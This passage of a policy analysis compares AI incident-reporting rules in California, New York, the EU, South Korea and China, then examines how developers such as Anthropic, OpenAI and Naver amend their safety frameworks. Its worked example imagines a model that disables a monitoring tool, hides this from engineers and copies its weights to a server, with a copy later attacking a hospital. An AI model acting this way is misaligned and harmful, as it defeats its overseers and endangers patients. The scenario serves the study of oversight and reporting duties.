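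A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definitions leave out some events that a government would probably want to know about. For example, they do not cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt, or a test result showing that a model could help design a weapon.

California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing. The summaries cover only what the company's own assessment found, and Anthropic described them as confidential when it endorsed the bill.

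GovAI considers the information in Anthropic's public risk reports broadly consistent with what California expects in these summaries. Anthropic therefore publishes much of what other large developers can report to the state privately.

The duty has also affected how people draft frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) had no section on internal-use reports in August 2025. METR added one in the November version, which also draws on SB 53.

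California's public records law does not give people access to the incident reports or the summaries. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so readers might learn that several models deceived their developers without finding out which ones.

#### New York

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, so developers covered by both laws will normally have to tell New York first. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act.

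A report filed on a short deadline may contain little more than the fact that something went wrong, but it lets officials start asking questions. If the developer waits until California's deadline, officials cannot do that during the first two weeks.

#### The European Union

The EU Code sets deadlines according to the type of harm. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office an initial report within:

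- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The Future of Life Institute lists what a signatory must report about an incident, including the timeline, the harm, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause. The signatory must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research papers, and give users a clear way to report incidents.

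The Code's larger advantage over the US laws is that the AI Office also receives the full model report when a model goes on sale in Europe, so it can learn about a dangerous ability without waiting for an incident. This requirement may not cover a model that a company never offers in Europe, so California's internal-use summaries are a useful addition.

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" even if, like Meta, they refuse to sign the Code. Providers that don't sign are not bound by the Code's exact deadlines. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the incident rules.

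#### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a company whose AI system exceeds the computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The company must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

These results could give the ministry a broad view of a developer's safety work. But the safety provision sets no fixed deadline for reporting an incident, so officials might have a good account of how a company handles emergencies and still hear late about a real one. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a company that can afford to train such a model.

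| Law or code | What officials receive | Deadline | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| SB 53, large developers | Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Nothing directly |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | No announcement of each incident |
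| EU Code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | No announcement of each incident |
| EU Code | Full model reports | When a model goes on the European market | A summary, if necessary |
| AI Basic Act | Results of safety work | No fixed incident deadline | No announcement of each incident |

### Which non-Western developers the laws cover

None of these laws exempts a company just for being foreign. The RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. South Korea's law requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative who can submit their safety results.

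The computing thresholds are likely to exclude more companies than geography does. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a tenth of the Californian and South Korean thresholds. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the others. Newer models may be much larger, but developers often do not publish enough for outsiders to calculate the total computation.

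The EU is therefore the most likely source of foreign reporting duties for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, provided they offer a sufficiently large model there. If the model poses systemic risk, they must report serious incidents even if they publish its weights. But the Code's deadlines apply to signatories, and the Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese, Korean or Emirati developer. A Chinese company that did not sign the Code would still have to report without undue delay, but it could dispute how much time that allows.

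Naver and Samsung are the companies most clearly within South Korea's jurisdiction, but they have the extra safety duties only if their systems exceed the threshold. If a Naver service runs on another company's large model, that company may have to report on the model even though Naver runs the service. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute could fall under any of these laws if they trained a large enough model and offered it in the relevant market. An Emirati model offered only in the UAE would probably fall under none of them.

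### One incident under all the rules

Suppose a large US developer trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and sells it in California, New York, Europe and South Korea. Its own engineers use the model too. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company discovers that during ordinary coding work the model switched off a monitoring tool, hid this from the engineers and copied its weights to a rented server. The company deletes the copy the same day, and nobody is hurt.

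New York has the earliest deadline. If the company determines on Monday that this is a critical safety incident, it must report to the state by Thursday 4 March. If it has signed the Code, it should report to the EU's AI Office by Saturday 6 March, because the model copied its own weights outside the company. It has until Tuesday 16 March to report to California. South Korea's ministry should eventually learn how the company manages such risks, but the company has no set deadline for reporting this event to the ministry.

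In the US, whether an incident is reported depends on the developer's judgement. The copied weights are not reportable on their own in California, because nobody was hurt. The deception is reportable only if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company that decided the episode was a harmless mistake might not report it, whereas the European rule on copied weights gives it less room to leave the episode unreported.

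Suppose the company missed a second copy, which breaks into a hospital's computers and puts patients in immediate danger. California's deadline falls to 24 hours. In Europe, the company has two days to report if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If a patient dies but the hospital keeps running, the European deadline for reporting the death is 10 days, which is longer than the deadline for stolen weights. The company could report everything at once.

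The frameworks add very little for officials in this case. Google DeepMind would aim to tell a government only if it judged that the model had reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated material risk, and it might decide that deleting the copy had solved the problem. Anthropic's old promise would have required a notice when the model first needed ASL-3 safeguards, but not a new one after an incident. Under its current policy, the episode would probably belong in the next public risk report, which might be months away.

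If the same thing happened at Naver or G42 with a model below all the thresholds, none of the duties described here would require a report to a government. Naver might tell the AI Safety Institute, and G42 might tell a regulator in Abu Dhabi, but neither has publicly named an event that would oblige it to do so. Copied weights would matter for DeepSeek only if it had not already released them. Chinese officials might hear about the episode under domestic rules if it involved unlawful content or misuse.

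None of the four legal systems requires the developer to announce an incident publicly when it reports it to the government, so the public might not hear about any of these cases. A hospital attack would probably become news anyway. The deleted copy might appear only as one unnamed incident in California's annual summary, unless the company chose to write about it or an employee spoke up.

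## What Chinese developers file with regulators and what the public can see

Chinese developers promise governments very little in their public policies, but Chinese law requires them to provide a lot of information when they open an AI service to the public. A chatbot provider must submit its safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and test accounts that let officials question the model. Most of this concerns unlawful or harmful content, so officials could review it all without learning whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

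A public chatbot usually has to go through both algorithm filing and generative AI service filing. In algorithm filing, a company describes an algorithm to the CAC shortly after launch. In generative AI service filing, officials examine and test the service before the public can use it.

### Algorithm filing

The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also apply to algorithms that generate content, filter search results or dispatch workers, according to *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project.

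A provider has to file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Chinese lawyers read these phrases as covering more than social networks. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, 王 and 杨 note that the CAC's definition includes chat groups, short videos and information sharing, and they advise companies that any information service for the public may count.

A second set of rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), extended the duty to "deep synthesis" from 10 January 2023. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that this is the Chinese legal term for techniques that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people. The duty also applies to "technical supporters", which supply the technology to other companies, so a developer may have to file even if another business runs the app.

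The procedure has four steps:

1. The company registers itself in the CAC's online filing system, and officials check its details.
2. Within 10 working days of starting the service, it submits its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
3. Officials have 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, they grant the filing, issue a number and publish it. If not, they must explain why.
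4. The company displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information.

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local guide to both procedures, also lists a signed commitment and a description of how the company manages algorithm safety.

Under the rules, officials grant the filing if the documents are complete, so a filing number is not evidence that anyone has tested the algorithm. The company also writes a self-assessment. Officials may assess the algorithm separately and order the company to fix problems, but they do not have to do so before granting the filing.

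The fine for failing to file is 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000), and it applies only if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. A company that files false documents can face the same fine and lose its filing. Officials can also make it suspend information updates, which would probably hurt a large platform more than the fine.

#### The duty to update a filing

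If any of the filed information changes, the company has 10 working days to update it. If it closes the service, it has 20 working days to cancel the filing. The rules do not specify whether a new version of a model counts as a change.

The text can be read either way on whether a company must update its filing when it replaces the model behind its chatbot with a much more capable one. If the name, form of service, field of use and type of algorithm all stayed the same, the company could argue that it has nothing to update. Officials could reply that the self-assessment report is also part of the filing and now describes the old model.

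### Generative AI service filing

The second procedure grew out of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA reproduces in translation. Article 17 requires providers of services with the same public opinion or mobilisation properties to carry out a security assessment and complete algorithm filing. Officials developed a separate examination before launch in practice, and Article 17 does not describe it.

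The Guangzhou guide sets out how this examination works:

1. The company contacts the provincial CAC office and obtains a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, prepares the documents and creates test accounts.
3. Provincial officials review the documents and test the service for safety. If it fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and submits them again.
4. The provincial office forwards a successful application to the CAC's national office, which reviews the documents again and carries out a technical review.
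5. If the service passes, the company receives a filing number and the CAC adds the service to its public list. If it fails, the company has to file again.

This filing procedure works more like a licence than paperwork, because officials can keep a service off the market. The guide gives no time limit for either review.

The company submits information about its training data, algorithms and content moderation, along with the safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation switched on and one with it switched off. Officials can use the second kind to see what the model produces without the company's filters.

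Applications that only call a model with an existing filing go through registration, a lighter procedure that does not require a safety assessment report. This is reasonable for a small company that adds a chatbot to its website, but it means officials rely mostly on the original filing to judge the model.

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed the full procedure by the end of 2025 and that local regulators had registered 435 applications. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 services and 46 applications in January and February, and a later notice on Digital Policy Alert adds 72 services and 49 applications for March and April. The combined totals are 868 services and 530 applications, so the procedure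 reaches far more companies than SB 53.

### The tests in the national standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how companies should assess a generative AI service and supports officials' work on filings. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" in the standard's number marks it as recommended, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix for reference. A company that ignored them would probably still have trouble with its filing.

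The standard lists 31 risks in training data and AI output. Eight involve political or otherwise prohibited content, such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other fourteen include breaches of copyright or privacy, harm to someone's physical or mental health, and inaccurate answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

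To test for these risks, the company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and 20 on each of the others. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Output without any of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | 90% in each check |
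| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type of data | 98% acceptable |

A model could give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass the first test. The standard applies the test to the model's original output, before any filter processes it, so the test is less lenient than it seems. The company then has to monitor what users type and can suspend those who repeatedly enter unlawful material.

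The limit on wrong refusals stops a company from passing by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The questions that a general-purpose model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, along with subjects such as gender and health. The company therefore has to train the model to answer these questions acceptably instead of avoiding them.

Several companies without a published framework helped to write these tests. The standard's drafting organisations include Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and 01.AI, as well as DeepSeek, and Zhipu helped to draft the 2024 version. These companies have staff who can design detailed safety tests, so a lack of expertise is unlikely to be the main reason they have published less about severe risks.

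It is less clear how strictly companies follow the standard. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly. *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, an overview of CSET's translations (2025), raises the same doubt and adds that China's standards body often delays publishing its standards. The standard appeared online about two months after the authorities issued it.

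### What the filings leave out

#### Biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks

The list of 31 risks does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some of the 31 could partly cover such dangers. For example, a company might put a question about making nerve gas under terrorism, national security or harm to health, and the model would have to refuse it. But the company writes its own questions and could fill those categories without asking about weapons.

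A refusal test would also be a poor substitute for the capability tests in a frontier safety framework. It measures whether a model refuses forbidden questions, while a capability test measures what the model could do if its refusals failed. A model could refuse every dangerous request and still cross a capability threshold. This especially matters for open-weight models, because people who download one can train it to stop refusing.

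The standard's security rules have a similar limit. Companies must check their code for vulnerabilities, look for backdoors in the model and monitor attempts to attack it. These checks help protect the model, but they do not measure whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) translates an earlier version, which the same standards committee released in February 2024. That version included a clause instructing providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The clause also named malware and biological and chemical weapons. It had no test or pass mark, but officials could at least have cited it when asking a company about these risks. The 2025 standard does not include the clause.

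#### Unreleased models and open weights

The Interim Measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally without filing anything under these rules. The exemption also appears to cover models that Chinese companies offer only to foreign customers.

It is less clear how the rules apply to open weights. The Measures define a provider as someone who uses generative AI to provide a service, including through a programming interface. A company that uploads model weights for others to download does not clearly fit this definition. Officials could argue that it is a technical supporter under the deep synthesis rules and therefore has to file its algorithm. Even then, it might only have to complete the filing paperwork, not the examination before launch.

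Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek usually run a chatbot as well as publishing weights, so officials have a chance to examine some version of the model. Under the 2024 document, companies that build services on another developer's foundation model were also to use one that the developer had filed, which gave open-weight developers a commercial reason to file. But the filing applies to the service in China and does not stop someone abroad from using the downloaded weights.

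### What a citizen can read

China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) notes that ordinary users can look up filings in the CAC's online system. The Guangzhou guide describes a short public text on an algorithm's basic principles, how it operates, and where and for what purpose the company uses it. The national list of generative AI services identifies each service and its filing but does not include the safety assessment.

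DeepSeek publishes its own statement, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, separate from the CAC's entry. It covers similar topics in more detail and indicates how much a curious user can learn. The table compares it with the documents listed in the Guangzhou guide, though DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, where officials may ask for slightly different documents.

| Subject | What DeepSeek tells the public | What officials receive in a service filing |
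|---|---|---|
| How the model works | A general account of training and text prediction | The provider's account of its algorithms and functions |
| Training data | Broad categories and a description of filtering | Training data information and labelling rules |
| Safety tests | It carries out assessments and red-teaming, but gives no results | The safety assessment report and test questions |
| Content moderation | Little detail | Moderation information and blocked keywords |
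| Access to the model | A public chatbot and downloadable weights | Test accounts with and without extra moderation |

What regulators and the public can see differs most for safety tests. In its statement, DeepSeek says that it tests its models, but not what it asked them, how often they failed or what it did about the failures. Officials should have at least some of this information for the risks in the standard. DeepSeek later promised a model card with every release, which would give the public a summary too.

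Officials have less of an advantage in access to DeepSeek's models, because the company publishes the weights and independent researchers with enough computing power can also run the models without its filters. For a closed Chinese model, the regulator may be the only party outside the company with an unmoderated test account.

Officials can also learn more than the public about training data. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data in its *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. Article 19 of the Interim Measures lets inspectors require a provider to explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, and to give them technical help. Inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential, so a company's answers do not automatically become public.

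The standard requires providers to tell users who and what their service is suitable for, what its limitations are and what personal information it collects. They must also summarize the models and algorithms the service uses. Providers can meet all of these requirements without publishing any test results.

### Incident reports

Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires providers that discover illegal content to stop generating or spreading it, remove it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the relevant authorities. If a user is using the service to break the law, the provider must restrict or suspend that user where appropriate, keep records, and report this as well. The article does not specify how many hours or days providers have to report.

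The rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis include a similar duty to report unlawful information, and the deep synthesis rules specifically cover people who use a service to spread false information. These duties are broader than SB 53 in one way, because a single unlawful answer can trigger a report even if nobody is hurt. But a provider whose model deceived the provider's own engineers could have no unlawful content to report.

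China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since 1 November 2025, may cover more serious events. They apply to network operators in general and require reports on incidents above a certain severity. Most operators must tell the provincial CAC office within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report. New York, by comparison, will give AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident.

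These deadlines are very short, but the rules define an incident by the harm to networks, systems or data. In the example of the model that copies its weights to a rented server, the event might not be severe enough to report if the company deletes the copy and nothing else happens. If a second copy attacks a hospital, the hospital would probably have to report the attack on its own network. The developer's duty is less clear unless its systems also suffer serious harm. Officials might hear about the attack within hours but take much longer to learn which model caused it.

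The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, covers deceptive models, but it is guidance and creates no duty to report them. The authorities issued the standard GB/T 45654 five months earlier, so a future version could turn some of this guidance into tests that companies have to pass.

### New rules in 2026

Officials have mostly extended the system to more kinds of service. The law firm Merits & Tree's monthly review, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that rules on AI that interacts with people in a humanlike way took effect in July. In the same month the CAC announced that seven generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filings. The national standard already covers such services. For example, the phone must store safety logs, and the provider must regularly update its list of blocked keywords when the phone is online.

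Enforcement also focuses on content and applications. Merits & Tree reports that the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. Companies therefore seem to have good reason to take the content rules seriously, even if the fines for failing to file an algorithm are small.

Two developments could widen the system's scope. In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued trial measures on ethics reviews of AI, which *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces in a rough machine translation. The measures cover AI technology activities, not only public services, so they might lead companies to examine some models earlier. But the CAC would not learn of a dangerous capability from an internal ethics review alone. In July China's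 main planning agency called for faster work on a general AI law, which could create the reporting duties that the current rules lack.

### Are Chinese companies more open with their government?

Chinese companies probably tell their government more than US companies do. Before launching a public service, a Chinese provider must satisfy two levels of officials, who can test the model without its extra moderation. Inspectors can later ask about the training data and algorithms. These requirements apply regardless of the company's revenue or how much computation it used to train the model. In the US, most government testing before release is voluntary, and California mainly receives summaries that developers write themselves.

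This argument is largely right for ordinary public services. A Chinese official who wants to know how a chatbot answers questions about politics, privacy or discrimination has much better access than an official in California. The Chinese official can also stop the launch, whereas SB 53 does not require a company to get approval for a model.

The argument is much weaker for severe risks. A Chinese company can complete both filings without testing whether its model could help with a biological attack, and the rules do not require it to report a worrying result from such a test. If the company uses the model only internally, it may not have to file at all. By contrast, SB 53 requires large US developers to report on catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally.

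Chinese officials may still know more than companies are required to file. The companies work closely with government bodies on standards, and inspectors have broad powers to ask for technical help once a service is public. Officials could informally ask for even more, such as the unpublished frontier risk evaluation that DeepSeek reportedly carried out in 2025, which the filing rules did not require it to submit.

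## How frameworks are changed and what record is left

A company can weaken its safeguards without breaking any promise in its framework, because it can rewrite the framework. No developer discussed here gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a change. The developers differ more in the record they leave of changes, which determines whether readers can see that a promise was removed and ask why.

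To follow a framework over time, readers need to know who approves changes, whether the company announces them before they take effect, why the company is making them, exactly what changed and where to find the old text. Anthropic provides most of this information, while readers of Naver's framework have to compare two documents themselves to find the changes.

### The amendment clauses

METR found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025. Some set out a procedure, while others contain little more than a statement that the company expects to make changes.

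| Developer | Who approves a change | What the company promises to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The new version by its effective date, with a changelog |
| OpenAI | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | No fixed notice; version 2 includes a changelog |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Not named in the update clause | No changelog promised |
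| Meta (February 2025) | Not named in the update clause | No changelog promised |
| xAI (August 2025) | Not named | It "intends" to publish updates |
| G42 | Executive leadership, on a proposal from its governance board | All updates |
| Naver | No specific rule, but the board has the final say on AI safety | Nothing specific |

Anthropic has the most complete amendment clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Trust, which can therefore object to a change but cannot block it. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date", so it does not have to give advance notice. The clause requires a record of the differences but not the reasons for them, although Anthropic usually gives some. The clause requires Anthropic to keep the current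 version online but not earlier ones, although its website has every version since 2023.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but the public may never learn of a review that leads to no changes.

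Google DeepMind similarly promised in version 3.0 of its framework to review the text every year, or sooner if it had reason to think that the framework was no longer adequate or that the company was not following it properly. After a review, it could update its risk areas, thresholds, tests and safeguards. The review triggers are good, but the clause applies equally to changes that strengthen or weaken the framework.

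Meta wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document as the technology and its own understanding of the risks developed. Its newer document has a different title, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which makes changes harder to follow. A reader has to work out whether a promise that appears only in the older text still applies.

G42's promise is more specific than most of the American ones. The company commits to an annual external review that compares the framework with industry standards, and to more frequent reviews if AI capabilities advance quickly. G42 published the framework in February 2025, so the first review was due by early 2026. No findings or second version appear to be public. The review may still have taken place, because G42 promised to publish updates to the framework rather than the reviewers' conclusions, and outsiders would have no way to tell if a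 review had found nothing to change.

#### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards without amending its framework. If another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and does not protect it comparably, OpenAI may adjust what it requires of its own models in that area. It must meet four conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
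- It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's, and it shares information to support this claim.

A rival might release a model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon, with a filter that users can bypass in minutes. If OpenAI protected a similar model with a better filter, identity checks and human review of suspicious accounts, it could argue that ending the human review would add very little risk because attackers would use the rival's model anyway.

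This argument is reasonable, since strict safeguards on one model achieve less when people can easily get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI itself would decide whether the clause applies, and its standard could fall to just above that of a careless competitor. The clause also sets no deadline for the public acknowledgement and does not require OpenAI to restore the old safeguards if the rival withdraws its model.

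DeepSeek's relative tiers have a similar effect, because its requirements can loosen as other companies' models improve. DeepSeek would not have to edit the policy, so even a complete changelog would not show the change.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The framework must also explain how the developer revisits it and what triggers an update.

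The 30 days may run after the change rather than before it. A company could relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. The state might argue that the published text remained binding until the company replaced it, but the law does not clearly settle this. It also does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification. A company could justify a change by writing that its competitors have weaker safeguards, and California would have no power under this rule to reject it.

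SB 53 makes it risky for a company to abandon a commitment secretly. A large developer must comply with its framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does, so it has to either follow each commitment or publicly change it.

Signatories of the EU Code's safety chapter must include a version number, a date and a changelog with every framework update. The changelog must explain how and why they changed the framework. They must send the full text to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. Once a model is on the market, they must also assess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to doubt that it is adequate or that they are following it.

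The European rules produce a better record than California's, but mainly for the regulator. The public receives only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where necessary, as with model reports. China's duty to update an algorithm filing does not require a company to explain a change in its safety policy.

These rules also matter less if a company keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary one. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but Anthropic probably had no legal duty to justify the rewrite because it mainly uses a separate compliance framework to meet the law. The same would apply to OpenAI if it weakened its Preparedness Framework without changing the Frontier Governance Framework it uses for SB 53.

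### Anthropic's versions and the end of its pause pledge

For more than two years, Anthropic's policy was, in the words of version 2.2, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment bound Anthropic whether or not it had a lead over other companies.

#### Earlier changes

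Anthropic had already adjusted the policy several times. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic explained, the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The longer interval made the rule easier to keep, but readers could see the missed deadline, the new rule and the reason for it together.

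The same version changed the ability to replicate autonomously from a threshold that required stronger safeguards to a checkpoint that prompted more testing. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it had models at that level. In May, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Its changelog records all of these changes and gives reasons for them.

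The pause pledge had an exception that became much broader, and no changelog entry mentions the broader version. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely. By version 2.2, a footnote let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

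Anthropic now writes that the old policy required safeguards "without regard to" what other developers did. Given the footnote, that is slightly too strong.

#### Version 3.0

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

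In place of the pledge, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern highly capable models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
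- If strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay its own work if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

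None of these requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which may be the most likely situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but the old pledge would have required a pause in this one unless Anthropic invoked the footnote.

Anthropic announced the new version on 24 February, the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to comment first. The announcement described the update as a way to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy and add new measures for transparency and accountability. The policy's introduction more frankly calls the new approach a change from the previous one.

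Anthropic publishes redlines, which mark every edit, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its version page lists none for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. A redline of that version would be hard to read, so a list of deleted promises would have been more useful. Without one, readers could easily miss smaller deletions, such as that of the promise to notify the US government.

#### The record since February

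Publication helped outsiders improve the text. Readers pointed out that Anthropic's threshold for automated research was ambiguous, because AI "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to the abilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the abilities of AI systems. On its website, Anthropic called this a minor update that did not significantly change the policy. In the policy's changelog, which is more exact, Anthropic acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

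Anthropic revised the same threshold again in July. Version 3.4 clarifies that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall rate of progress steady. The company explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision is defensible, but it shows how a company can change when a commitment applies by editing a definition rather than the commitment itself.

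Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of staff who must receive unredacted risk reports, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

Anthropic now records changes in other places too. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the policy has changed since the previous report. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. One entry keeps the original wording of a goal for testing the company's own safeguards, its target date of January 2027, its completion date of 6 October 2026 and the date when Anthropic took it off the current list. Keeping this record makes it harder for a company to rewrite a goal after missing it and claim success.

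#### A first test of the new commitments

The new wording may already matter. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the future models and overall rate of progress it expects, not on what it has observed from current models. The day before, it had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

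As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of Anthropic's research. Under the old pledge, the next question would have been whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough for it to continue. Under the current policy, Anthropic also has to ask how close its competitors are. Its commitment to delay while in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which would be hard to establish while other companies are trying to automate the same work.

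### Naver's change from Beta to 2.0

Naver's rewrite was as thorough as Anthropic's, but Naver published much less about what it removed. Its first framework, which it now calls the Beta, addressed the risks of "loss of control", meaning AI systems severely disempowering humanity, and "misuse", which included using AI to develop biochemical weapons (Naver, 2024). Naver aimed to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance.

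| Subject | Beta, June 2024 | ASF 2.0, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Frontier models | AI services |
| Timing of evaluations | Every three months, or at a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch for high-risk services; no fixed interval |
| Loss of control | One of two main risk categories | Not a category |
| Biochemical weapons | Named as a misuse risk | Not named |
| When Naver will hold a system back | Stated | No explicit rule |

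The last row may be the most important. Under the Beta, Naver would withhold a general-purpose system that needed more safeguards until it had added them, and it would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards at all. Under ASF 2.0, Naver determines whether each service meets its safety standards, which suggests it could stop a launch, but it no longer describes a result that would make it do so.

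Naver says it changed direction because it is building AI into more of its services, those services increasingly combine several models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act has taken effect. These are good reasons to assess services as well as models, but they do not explain why Naver removed the regular model evaluations, which it could have kept alongside the new assessments.

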